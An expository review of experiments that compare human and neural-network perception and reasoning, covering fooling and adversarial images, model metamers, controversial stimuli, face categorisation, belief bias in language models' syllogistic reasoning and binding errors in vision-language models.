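People might be able to guess what a network will call a strange picture just by looking at it, without knowing the network's weights. If so, fooling images would be less uninterpretable than they seem. Zhou and Firestone tested this in eight online experiments with 1,800 people and five sets of adversarial images. They described a machine that names pictures but sometimes "gives surprising answers", and in seven of the experiments they asked people to guess its answer.

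The first experiment used 48 fooling images with regular shapes and colours, which AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects. People saw each image with AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from another image. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance. Some later experiments replaced the random label with AlexNet's second choice, such as "bagel" and "pretzel" for a round golden blob. Another offered all 48 labels. Others used television static, handwritten digits with some pixels altered, photographs with a patch of noise in one corner, and computer models of objects with a misleading surface texture.

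The averages below come from a reanalysis by Marin Dujmović, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

| Task | Options | Chance | Average agreement with the network | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative | 2 | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Fooling images, AlexNet's second choice | 2 | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
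| Fooling images, "guess the machine's label" | 48 | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Television static | 8 | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered digits | 9 | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Objects with a misleading texture | 2 | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

Zhou and Firestone do not think people recognised bagels in these images. They point out that people distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog, and a snakeskin shoe looks like a snake only in some respects. Neither a classifier nor the people in the experiments could express this difference, since both had to choose the option that fitted best, and that may be why their answers overlapped.

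### How 90% and 10% describe the same answers

With 48 labels, about 90% of participants were above chance, but on average they agreed with the network on only 10% of the images. Both figures are correct. Someone who guesses will match the network on one image in 48 on average, so two matches are enough to be above chance. If a person has a probability p of matching on each image, the probability of at least two matches is

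1 − (1 − p)^48 − 48p(1 − p)^47.

A person with a 10% probability of matching the network on each image has a 96% probability of counting as above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match as above chance, so 45% of participants would qualify if everyone guessed at random. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half or more of the images.

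Firestone reviewed *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* for the journal, which published his comments and the reply. He compared the two measures to two ways of judging a diet. If 95% of dieters lose some weight, nobody can call the diet totally ineffective, even if most of them lose only a pound. He and Zhou had set out to refute Nguyen and colleagues' description of fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", which Nguyen later told them might have been an overstatement. Dujmović and colleagues replied that Zhou and Firestone had also made stronger claims, such as "surprisingly universal agreement" with the machine's choices.

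The two sides disagree more about how to describe the data than about the data themselves. People clearly see something in many of these images, but they can rarely name the network's label. Their pooled answers matched it somewhat better. When people chose from 48 options, AlexNet's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10% by chance, and its average rank by popularity was about ninth.

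Another reanalysis of the same data, *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), counted only participants whose results were too good to be explained by luck. This lowered the share counted from 98% to 81% in the first experiment and from 88% to 47% with 48 labels. For the static it fell from 81% to 8%, but that drop is weak evidence because there were only eight trials and a participant had to match on at least five of them to count. A more informative finding is that, for the digits, people tended to answer "8" whatever the network's label was, which would produce roughly chance agreement if the labels were evenly spread.

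### Where the correct guesses came from

People's agreement with the network was almost the same whether they guessed its label or just said what the image was, so there is no sign that thinking about the machine helped them. Zhou and Firestone took this to mean that people's own judgments generally agree with the network's. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* suggests that people may have ignored the instructions and chosen the label that looked best in both cases.

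Zhou and Firestone recognised that someone might prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob only because bagels are golden, so they tried AlexNet's second choice as the alternative. Dujmović and colleagues objected that a network's second choice is not necessarily the most tempting alternative for a person. They took ten of the fooling images and chose three competing labels for each that shared some visible feature with it. For example, a bright orange curve that the network labelled "volcano" was also given the labels "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across the ten images, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random; chance was 25%. The network had been more than 99% confident with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

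Firestone objected that the researchers had picked these labels by eye, so it was no surprise that other people found them plausible too. This is a fair criticism of 28.5% as an estimate of typical agreement. But the result still shows that people saw features in the images that fit several labels about equally well, whereas the network assigned nearly all its probability to one.

Agreement also depended heavily on the image. In an earlier experiment with ten labels, it ranged from 5% to 59% across ten such images (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2019, *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*). One of the 48 images, labelled "chainlink fence", looks like a chainlink fence. For the 2020 paper, 100 people looked at five fooling images for each of ten labels and picked the ones that looked most and least like the labelled object. New participants then agreed with the network more often than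 chance on the best images and less often than chance on the worst, although the network was equally confident about both.

People did no better than guessing on some kinds of image. One was a set of noise-like images that Nguyen and colleagues made to fool a network trained on handwritten digits. Another was static that Dujmović and colleagues made by adjusting random pixels until AlexNet or ResNet-18 was more than 99% confident in a label. People had to pick which of three squares of static matched a label, and they didn't match any square to its label reliably more often than chance.

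The static in Zhou and Firestone's experiment was easier, perhaps because close inspection reveals a small, often central "object" in each square. Their participants also improved from trial to trial, which Zhou and Firestone thought might be due to practice. But all eight squares stayed on the screen throughout, so people could instead have improved by ruling out squares they had already matched to other labels.

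Zhou and Firestone conjectured that adversarial images will tend to resemble their labels if the noise is visible, the images fool many systems and the attacked system is about as accurate as people. Dujmović and colleagues tested 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label. People chose that label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but slightly less often than chance when the alternatives were competitive. This time, the researchers based the competing labels on suggestions from 20 other people, which partly answers Firestone's objection. But they had also removed any image that looked like the labelled object, which would have lowered agreement. A weak form of the conjecture may still hold, namely that many such images look more like their labels than like a random object.

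### Photographs that nobody altered

People might be better at predicting errors on pictures of real things. Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, studied this with natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered photographs that many networks misclassify. A network might label a bird casting a shadow "sundial" or a straw beach umbrella "broom". One collection of such photographs covers 200 of ImageNet's classes. *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* attributes networks' errors on these images to weaknesses such as reliance on colour and texture.

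In the first of five experiments, people correctly predicted which photographs machines would misclassify. They could have done so just by noticing that a photograph was unusual, so the next three experiments tested whether they could also predict *how* machines would misclassify it, and they could. People chose between two options in these first four experiments. In the fifth, they also anticipated errors when the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream.

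Choosing "sundial" from two options is still much easier than thinking of it unaided. People may also need a reason to suspect an error. *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (Folke, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports from earlier work that people tend to assume an AI system makes decisions as they do. Someone who clearly sees a bird would then expect the label "bird". Folke and colleagues found that people caught more errors when shown example images or saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer.

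The sundial and broom errors also make sense once someone points them out, because the shadow and the straw are easy to see. People who can predict errors on such photographs may not be able to predict errors that depend on patterns they cannot see. Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could find a gibbon in the altered panda, and noted that such changes can be too small to alter any pixel on a screen.

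### Perturbations that shift people's choices

People may not be able to see a gibbon in the panda, but the altered pixels could still slightly influence their judgment. To test this, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, showed 38 people photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of noise. People chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". The researchers had altered some photographs to make ten convolutional networks choose the wrong answer, changing pixel values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255. People can notice changes this large, but the changes don't make a cat look like a dog when people have time to look.

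Any visible noise might make a briefly shown image harder to recognise, so as a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the photograph. The upright patterns fooled two networks not used to make the patterns 57% to 89% of the time, while the inverted ones changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later analysed the human data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and reported that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright patterns than with the inverted ones.

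This control is imperfect, because an upright pattern might cover a cat's ears without adding anything dog-like. Elsayed and colleagues addressed this with a second test in which neither answer was right. They might alter a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the targeted answer more often than chance for all three pairs of animals or vegetables. Hiding part of the aeroplane is unlikely to explain this bias, which was reliable when people answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

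Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and made the changes much smaller, between 2 and 16 levels. They showed people two versions of the same photograph and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Each of the three main experiments had nearly 400 participants.

| The two versions | Possible flaw | Choices in the predicted direction, above 50% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, altered to look more or less cat-like to networks | One version may just be sharper | 3 to 5 points |
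| Another object, altered towards "cat", or with the same changes mirrored | One version may look more distorted | 5 to 7 points |
| Another object, altered towards "cat" or towards "truck" | The question makes little sense | 5 to 7 points |

The last experiment is the most convincing because people saw the same pairs of pictures under both questions, "more cat-like?" and "more truck-like?", and their choices changed with the question. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted picture would not have produced this change. Elsayed and Mozer (2024) add in their plain-language account, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary.

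### What a small bias shows

The effect was reliable even when no pixel changed by more than 2 levels, but it was very small. People chose the targeted picture 52% of the time in the last experiment, compared with 85.3% for a network that had not been used to make the changes. One way to compare these figures is to suppose that an observer detects the pattern on a share d of trials and guesses on the rest. The targeted picture then wins with probability

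p = d + (1 − d)/2, so d = 2p − 1.

That gives 4% for people and about 71% for the network. The model is crude, since people might instead receive a very weak signal on every trial, and inattention also moves their score towards 50%. But it shows the size of the difference better than saying that the changes "influence" both.

The bias is still evidence that some brittle patterns are not just artefacts of networks, because eyes and brains process images very differently from a classifier. Veerabadran and colleagues similarly conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical regularities in natural images. They also found that imitating the eye's blur when making the changes was not essential, although Elsayed and colleagues had suspected it was important.

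This argument covers only the part of the pattern that affects people, and the method may have favoured such parts. Both teams made image changes that had to fool several networks at once, and in the 2023 experiments without a time limit, the changes also had to work after the image was rotated, resized or shifted. Elsayed and colleagues note that adversarial changes that work under more conditions sometimes look more meaningful to people. For example, a cat image altered so that networks label it "computer" from many angles has visibly computer-like features.

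Some of the shared signal may therefore consist of faint but ordinary shapes. When Veerabadran and colleagues compared changes made with transformers and with convolutional networks, people chose the transformer version as more like the target 10 to 13 percentage points more often than chance. The transformer changes contained more edges, and people's preferences correlated weakly (0.16) with the difference in edges. If people respond to edges, the experiments are weaker evidence that they share networks' sensitivity to patterns with no visible structure.

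People and networks can also share a feature but give it different weight. When people had to name what was in an altered photograph, they made few errors even with changes of 16 levels. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain may protect people who have time to look, because a very brief glimpse limits feedback. The later experiments complicate this idea, since a small bias remained with unlimited time. Feedback might still reduce the effect, but Veerabadran and colleagues list other differences that could also matter, including people's richer visual experience and their use of sight for many purposes besides naming objects.

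## Images designed to separate human and machine categories

Altering a photograph shows how a network's answer changes for images close to the original. To find out what else the network puts in the same category, researchers can start from random noise, build an image that meets an exact condition inside the network, and ask people what they see. They can also build images on which two networks disagree and use people's answers to judge between the networks.

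### Images with the same internal response

Two lights can contain different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same colour. Such lights, called metamers, show which differences the eye discards. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues applied this idea to neural networks in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A model metamer is an artificial image or sound that produces nearly the same response inside a network as a natural one.

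To make one, they gave a network a photograph, for example of a bear, and recorded the numbers a_1 to a_n at one stage of processing. They then gave it random noise, which produced different numbers b_1 to b_n at the same stage, and calculated the mismatch:

√((a_1 − b_1)² + … + (a_n − b_n)²) / √(a_1² + … + a_n²).

A program adjusted the pixels of the noise over 24,000 steps to reduce the mismatch, while keeping the weights fixed. The procedure did not push the image towards or away from looking like a bear.

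A metamer that matches the network's response to a photograph at one stage also matches it at every later stage, so the network gives both images the same label. For example, if a stage only adds two pixel values, the pairs (3, 5) and (7, 1) both give 8, and no later stage can distinguish them. A fooling image only has to produce a confident label, but a metamer matched at a late stage also reproduces the internal response to a real photograph of a bear, so a quirk in the final step from features to labels cannot explain the error.

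Feather and colleagues made metamers from 400 photographs in 16 categories. People saw each image for 0.3 seconds and then picked a category, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. For sounds, people heard two seconds of speech and typed the middle word, which was one of 793 possible words. If a network discards only what people discard when they recognise things, people should be able to recognise its metamers.

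People mostly could not recognize the metamers. The first ten vision networks included standard convolutional networks and several trained on much larger datasets, among them CLIP. Metamers from early stages looked much like the original photographs, but people's accuracy fell at later stages and ended near chance. Many metamers from late stages looked like noise, and people's wrong answers to them had no reliable pattern. Two speech networks gave the same result.

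### Which training helped

Several popular explanations for the gap between people and networks did not account for this result. Networks trained without labels had equally unrecognisable metamers at their final stages, so labels were not the cause. Training on stylized images, which makes networks rely more on shape, did not make the metamers more recognisable. Networks that classified distorted photographs more accurately did not have more recognisable metamers either, although accuracy on such photographs is a common measure of how closely networks resemble people.

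Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with random changes of the same size did not. People still found late metamers harder to recognise than photographs. The improvement did not depend simply on how well a network resisted attack. Among 25 adversarially trained vision networks, the correlation between resistance and recognisability was 0.31, too weak to rule out chance. *Study: Deep neural networks don't see the world the way we do* (MIT News, 2023) quotes Feather as saying that "we don't really know why" this training has such a large effect.

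Many networks shrink their grid of numbers by skipping some of them, which can turn a fine pattern into a false coarse one, an effect called aliasing. Feather and colleagues modified AlexNet to blur the grid before shrinking it, and compared this version with another AlexNet whose first stage imitated the brain's primary visual cortex. The two were about equally resistant to attack, but the version with less aliasing had much more recognisable metamers, mainly at intermediate stages. Some of the mismatch between networks and humans therefore seems to come from the way networks shrink the grid.

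### Quirks of a single network

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other networks. Like people, the other networks mostly failed to recognise metamers from the late stages of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. Across 219 stages of the vision networks, people and other networks largely recognised the same metamers. Both recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, which suggests that the training removed some of each network's peculiarities.

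This complicates the idea that machines share a single non-human way of seeing. Adversarial examples often fool several networks, perhaps because those networks learned the same non-robust features. Metamers, by contrast, show what a network ignores, and ordinary training may let different networks ignore different things. A network that labels a square of noise "bear" can therefore be making an error that neither humans nor machines in general make.

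People might also have personal metamers, but nobody can measure a brain precisely enough to build them. Feather and colleagues argue that recognition systems need not have them, since changes to training and design reduced them. This argument is reasonable, but it does not show that people lack them. Passing the test would also show little on its own. A program that copied its input without recognising anything would pass, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

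### Images on which two networks disagree

A metamer tests one network at a time. To decide which of two networks better explains human vision, researchers need images for which the networks predict different human answers. Ordinary images rarely meet this requirement, because accurate networks agree on most of them. In the invented crockery example near the start, only the last two objects separated the two programs, and the programs' creator knew the rules and so could pick those objects. Researchers don't know the rules of real networks in this way, so they have to search for images that separate them.

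Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, introduced such a search. A controversial stimulus is an input optimised so that two models classify it differently. If network A should answer "7" and network B should answer "3", the simplest score for an image x is

C(x) = min{p_A(7 | x), p_B(3 | x)},

where each p is the probability that a network gives to its assigned label. The minimum matters because an average could reach 0.5 with one network certain and the other unconvinced. With the minimum, the score is high only if both networks are confident. Golan and colleagues let their networks detect several digits or none, so their full score also required A to reject "3" and B to reject "7". They started from noise and adjusted the pixels to raise the score.

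Because the networks disagree, at least one of them must differ from people, and both do if people see a 4 or no digit at all. The method therefore does not need a correct label in advance, whereas a standard adversarial attack assumes that its changes to an image have not altered what people see.

Golan and colleagues compared nine networks trained on handwritten digits. Thirty people rated how likely each digit was to be present in 100 ordinary images and 720 controversial ones, each designed to make two of the networks disagree. When both networks were ordinary classifiers, the controversial images were usually meaningless to people. One of these classifiers had also been trained on images without digits, but it still detected digits in the meaningless images.

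The best predictions of people's ratings came from a generative model, which learns what images of each digit look like and chooses the digit that makes the image most probable. In a second experiment, which used small colour photographs, a hybrid of this approach and ordinary classification predicted the ratings best. No network predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

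In *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*, a 2026 interview from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, Kriegeskorte concludes that generative computations play an important role in human recognition. The evidence for this is mixed. On ordinary digits, standard classifiers predicted people's responses better than the generative model. In the experiment with colour photographs, the hybrid was not reliably better than adversarially trained networks on the controversial images, so much of its overall lead came from the ordinary images.

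What people see also depends on how the search builds its images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searched for similar disagreements using a diffusion model, an image generator that kept the results close to real handwriting. For nearly 80% of the images, at least four in five human answers were one of the two target digits. Yet one network's uncertainty about these images barely correlated with people's disagreement (0.08) until it was trained further on human answers (0.74). The generator, more than the network, may therefore have made the images look ambiguous to people.

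### Robust classifiers and human choices

Meaningless images are not an ideal test of where a network draws the line between categories, because a classifier trained to tell lions from ships may never have learned to tell lions from things that are not objects. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) therefore built images with object-like forms for *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used the images to test adversarially trained classifiers, since that training might have given the classifiers more human-like categories.

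They used four: ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, which are convolutional, and ViT-B and Swin-L, which are transformers. For each image, they picked two of the four and gave each a different target label. They then searched the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, which included settings for how strongly each of the two classes should influence the picture. The search tried 22 candidates at a time, kept moving towards the better ones, and minimised

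L = −log p_A(first label | x) − log p_B(second label | x).

Either term becomes large if its classifier gives the target label a low probability, so the search has to satisfy both.

The labels came from four animal classes in ImageNet, such as lion and golden retriever, and four vehicle classes, such as race car and container ship. These eight classes give 56 ordered pairs of labels, and four classifiers form six pairs. Reznik and colleagues ran at least eight searches for each combination of label pair and classifier pair and kept the three most controversial images, which gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two target labels with no time limit, and each image received ten judgments.

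| Predictor of one person's choice | Images | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| One of the four classifiers | Built to make it disagree with another | 48.6% to 51.3% |
| Majority of the other nine people | The same images | 85.0% to 86.8% |
| One of the four classifiers | Built with two of the other three | 64.6% to 72.0% |
| One of 17 further robust classifiers | All 1,008 | 60.7% to 73.2%, average 67.3% |
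| One other person | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

The design partly determines the percentages in the first row, so they don't by themselves show that the classifiers failed to recognize the images. The two classifiers in each pair always gave opposite answers, so each human choice matched exactly one of them. Every pair supplied the same number of images, so the four percentages had to average about 50% whatever people chose.

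None of the four classifiers came close to matching people, and none stood out from the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed one classifier's preferences, that classifier predicted 85.5% to 87.9% of the choices on images built against it, and the other three would have had to average roughly 38%. Real people's choices within each pair split no more unevenly than 58 to 42, a difference that could be due to chance.

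Human uncertainty does not explain this mismatch. When all ten people chose the same label, the classifiers still matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. When people said they were certain, the range was 48.0% to 52.6%. On a measure that also accounted for confidence, the two convolutional networks corresponded only weakly with people, scoring 0.10 and 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match.

### Selected images and ordinary ones

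These images show that large mismatches exist, but not how common they are. If two classifiers disagreed about only one picture in a million, a good enough search could still collect 1,008 such pictures. Reznik and colleagues also kept the most controversial results from repeated searches. The 50% figure therefore doesn't measure how often the classifiers would differ from people on ordinary photographs. On those, the classifiers scored between 71.0% and 79.7% when choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet labels.

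Classifiers that took no part in building an image offer a fairer comparison. The four classifiers did much better than chance on images built with pairs that did not include them. Much of the mismatch in the first row therefore came from quirks of the targeted classifiers, as with metamers. But a gap remained for the 17 further classifiers, which the search never targeted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, they averaged about 0.35 with individual people, while people averaged about 0.63 with one another.

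Even this comparison is not neutral, because the 17 classifiers may share weaknesses that the search exploited in the four that shaped the images, whereas the search never targeted people. The 17 had much in common with those four, including adversarial training, and some had similar designs. On average, the 17 agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. In the early comparisons of error consistency on distorted photographs, networks resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The results probably differ partly because these images were selected to divide classifiers.

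The title's claim that robustness does not guarantee human categories is well supported. Among the 17 classifiers, resistance to attack did not predict agreement with people, much as it did not predict how recognisable metamers were. Adversarial training only teaches a network to keep its answer when each pixel of a training photograph changes slightly, so it gives no direct guidance about images far from any photograph. However, Reznik and colleagues did not test classifiers without adversarial training, so their results cannot show whether the training brought these networks closer to people. It may have, as it did for metamers.

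### The same answer from the same features

A person and a network can give an image the same label for different reasons. For example, a network might recognise horses by a watermark that happened to appear on the horse photographs in its training set. *Grounding deep neural network predictions of human categorization behavior* (Daube, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a University of Glasgow study, tested whether people and networks gave the same responses because of the same facial features.

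The researchers used a computer model of faces that let them control three-dimensional shape separately from skin texture. Fourteen people saw six random faces at a time, chose the one most like a colleague they knew, and rated the resemblance. They did this 1,800 times for each of four colleagues. The researchers also trained five networks on about three million generated faces. The networks had the same basic design but different tasks, such as naming the person or redrawing the face from the front, whatever the original angle.

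For each participant, the researchers fitted one formula to predict the ratings from a network's most compressed layer and another to predict them from the known shape of each face. They then measured, trial by trial, how much information about the ratings the two predictions shared. A large overlap suggests that the layer predicts the ratings because it represents the same aspects of shape that influenced the participant. Texture did not predict the ratings.

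The network that redrew faces from the front predicted people's judgements best, and networks that predicted better also overlapped more with face shape. However, a much simpler method, which summarised the pixels with 512 numbers and used no neural network, came close. From these trials alone, one could easily conclude that a summary of pixels adequately explains how people judge faces.

Daube et al. then turned the faces 30 degrees to either side, aged them to 80 or changed their sex, and asked 12 new people to identify the colleagues shown. The pixel summary did slightly better than the front-view network on aged faces but clearly worse on turned ones. The front-view network came closest to people overall. The new views thus separated two accounts that the original faces had barely distinguished.

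This is more direct evidence about features than a matching label, because the experimenters knew and controlled the shape of every face. But the formulas were fitted to each person's ratings, and attempts to read the ratings from the networks without this fitting failed. The results therefore show that a layer contained the shape information people used, but not that the network relied on it for its own task.

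## Tests of human and machine errors in language and visual reasoning

Daube and colleagues could link people's judgements to particular facial features because they controlled the shape of every face. Researchers use the same approach to study the mistakes of language models and vision-language models. They change the suspected cause of a mistake and keep the rest of the problem as similar as they can. If they are right about the cause, the mistake should become more or less common. Several of these experiments used models that are now obsolete. Newer models might not make some of these mistakes, because many are "reasoning models", which developers train to write out intermediate steps before answering.

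### Logic problems with believable conclusions

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. People often judge an argument instead by whether they believe the conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with two arguments of the same form. In one, all students read and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays. In the other, all students read and some people who read are professors, so some students are professors. Both are invalid, because the readers in the second premise may not include any students, but people accept the first much more often. In a 1983 experiment, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

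Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems, so that they could not have been in the models' training data, and filled each logical form with believable, unbelievable or nonsense content. They gave the problems to people and to models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Both groups were more accurate when belief and logic supported the same answer. In both, the most common effect of belief was to accept an argument because its conclusion was believable. Even among problems of the same type, those that were harder for people tended to be harder for models.

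Another of their tests used the Wason selection task, in which people see four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7 and choose which to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The right choice is D and 7, but many people choose D and 3. They do much better when the cards represent drinkers and the rule is about the legal drinking age. Most of the models also did reliably better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones.

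Because the logical form stayed the same, these results are good evidence that content affected the models' answers, but they do not establish that it did so in the same way as in people. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, looked for the cause inside newer models. They averaged a model's internal activations over arguments it had called valid and subtracted the average over those it had called invalid, which gave a direction representing "valid". They found a direction for "plausible" in the same way, using single statements that the model had called true or false.

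The "valid" and "plausible" directions overlapped considerably, with a similarity of 0.53 to 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. For two comparison concepts, the similarity to "valid" was between −0.17 and 0.13. Adding the "plausible" direction to a model's internal numbers could change whether it judged an argument valid, so the overlap is a likely cause of the bias.

To measure the bias itself, Bertolazzi and colleagues compared plausible with implausible conclusions separately for valid and invalid arguments. If A is a model's accuracy on one kind of problem, the content effect is

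CE = ½ [(A(valid, plausible) − A(valid, implausible)) + (A(invalid, implausible) − A(invalid, plausible))].

It is 0 if plausibility makes no difference and 1 if plausibility fully determines the answer.

| Argument and conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct answer | Qwen3-14B, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
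| Valid, implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid, plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid, implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Content effect | 0.348 | 0.096 | 0.213 | 0.014 |

Step-by-step reasoning removed most of the bias in both models. The two directions still overlapped about as much as before, so reasoning seems to limit the overlap's effect without removing the overlap. The table also shows that Qwen3-14B's bias, though human-like overall, produced a different mixture of errors. When the model answered directly, it mostly erred by rejecting valid arguments with implausible conclusions, whereas people mostly err by accepting invalid ones with believable conclusions.

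The best models of 2025 hardly showed the bias. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 100% right when logic and belief agreed and 99.2% when they conflicted. At the other extreme, Llama 3.2 3B scored 82.0% and 35.2%, an apparent bias of 46.9 percentage points.

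The large gaps are less informative than they look, because the problems on which logic and belief agreed were mostly invalid and those on which they conflicted were mostly valid. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, which would look like a bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B accepted only 16% of the valid arguments, so most of its gap probably comes from a tendency to answer "incorrect". The same is probably true of Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, a reasoning model with a gap of 28 points. It accepted 43% of valid arguments and almost no invalid ones, which alone would produce a gap of about 30 points. The content effect measure used by Bertolazzi and colleagues avoids this problem because it never compares valid arguments with invalid ones.

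Asking for intermediate steps does not always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to reason step by step and ignore plausibility often still wrote seemingly logical steps that led to the believable answer. The experiment limited each response to 512 tokens, so it tests reasoning less strongly than an experiment with a model trained to write long solutions would. Related mistakes also persist in probability problems. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that recent models performed markedly differently on textbook exercises than on problems with counterintuitive answers, and that results depended significantly on the models' thinking settings.

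Some reasoning models now err in the opposite direction. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so "If 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside" follows from "2 + 2 is not 5". People generally reject such an inference. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, found that four open-weight reasoning models accepted nearly every argument of this form. Telling the models to judge by common sense only partly moved them towards everyday answers. The researchers labelled the everyday answers themselves, so the study does not measure how often ordinary people would disagree. Still, it suggests that training can replace a human-like error with one that few people would make, although accepting the inference is not an error if the user wanted formal logic.

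### Colours and shapes that change places

People who glance briefly at a green square and a red circle sometimes report a red square. Psychologists call this error an illusory conjunction. It is a failure of binding, the process of keeping track of which features belong to the same object.

The binding problem arises when a system represents several objects with one shared set of features. Suppose a network has one feature for each colour and one for each shape, and simply adds up the features in a picture. A red square with a green circle then gives

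red + square + green + circle,

and a green square with a red circle gives exactly the same sum. The network has recorded every feature correctly but cannot tell the two pictures apart. It could avoid this by having a separate feature for every combination, but eight colours and eight shapes would then require 64 features instead of 16. Anything it learned about red triangles would also not carry over to other red things. People mostly solve the problem by attending to one object at a time, and they make binding errors when they are too hurried to do so.

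In *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) tested whether difficulty combining features explains why models that describe complicated photographs well can fail on a few coloured shapes. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two other models to look for a target among as many as 50 other objects. When the target was a green circle among red circles, colour alone identified it, and every model was always right. When the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, the models had to combine colour and shape. Accuracy was then about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number grew. Because the models made no errors when colour alone was enough, the number of objects cannot fully explain these failures. The results were similar for three-dimensional spheres and cubes, so the difficulty was not limited to letters.

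Counting followed a similar pattern. The models were accurate with up to about five objects and much less accurate with six or more. This is close to the human limit of four to six objects when people have no time to count one by one. The models did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects looked the same.

Campbell and colleagues then had the models list every object in a scene, and varied how many chances there were to mix up the objects' features. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle create one such chance, because swapping features can produce a yellow X that is not there. The models made more errors when scenes had more of these triplets. However, the researchers created more triplets by using fewer colours and shapes, and the repetition might make a list harder to complete for other reasons.

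The researchers also tried to reduce the interference directly, in puzzles that required comparing pairs of objects. GPT-4v identified every feature correctly in 85% of the puzzles when all the pairs were in one picture, and in 100% when each pair had its own picture. This supports the binding explanation, although each separate picture also contained fewer objects.

Campbell and colleagues conclude from these failures that the models must represent colours and shapes as separate, reusable features. A network with a dedicated feature for each combination of colour and shape would not be expected to make more mistakes when features repeat. This is one of the better inferences from errors to internal processing because it depends on which scenes cause errors, not just on how many errors there are. The models' mistakes resemble those of people in a hurry, but people rarely make them when they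 can look for as long as they like.

In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) later identified components in vision-language models that use location to keep track of objects, whatever the objects are. They traced binding errors to failures of these components, so the errors seem to come from an unreliable binding mechanism rather than the lack of one.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that modern models are still markedly worse at binding than the brain, especially in cluttered scenes, though the studies it cites date from 2023 to 2025. The benefit of longer reasoning is less clear. In the search task, Campbell and colleagues told the models to describe each shape before answering, but this was not enough. If the mix-up happens while a model processes the picture, more text may not undo it. Looking at one part of the picture at a time would be closer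 to what people do.

### Letters, tokens and improbable answers

Language models miscount letters partly because they receive tokens instead of letters. In the experiments by Rabe and colleagues and by Larni and colleagues, spelling information and step-by-step reasoning each reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. Reasoning probably helps because a model that writes a word out letter by letter gives each letter its own token.

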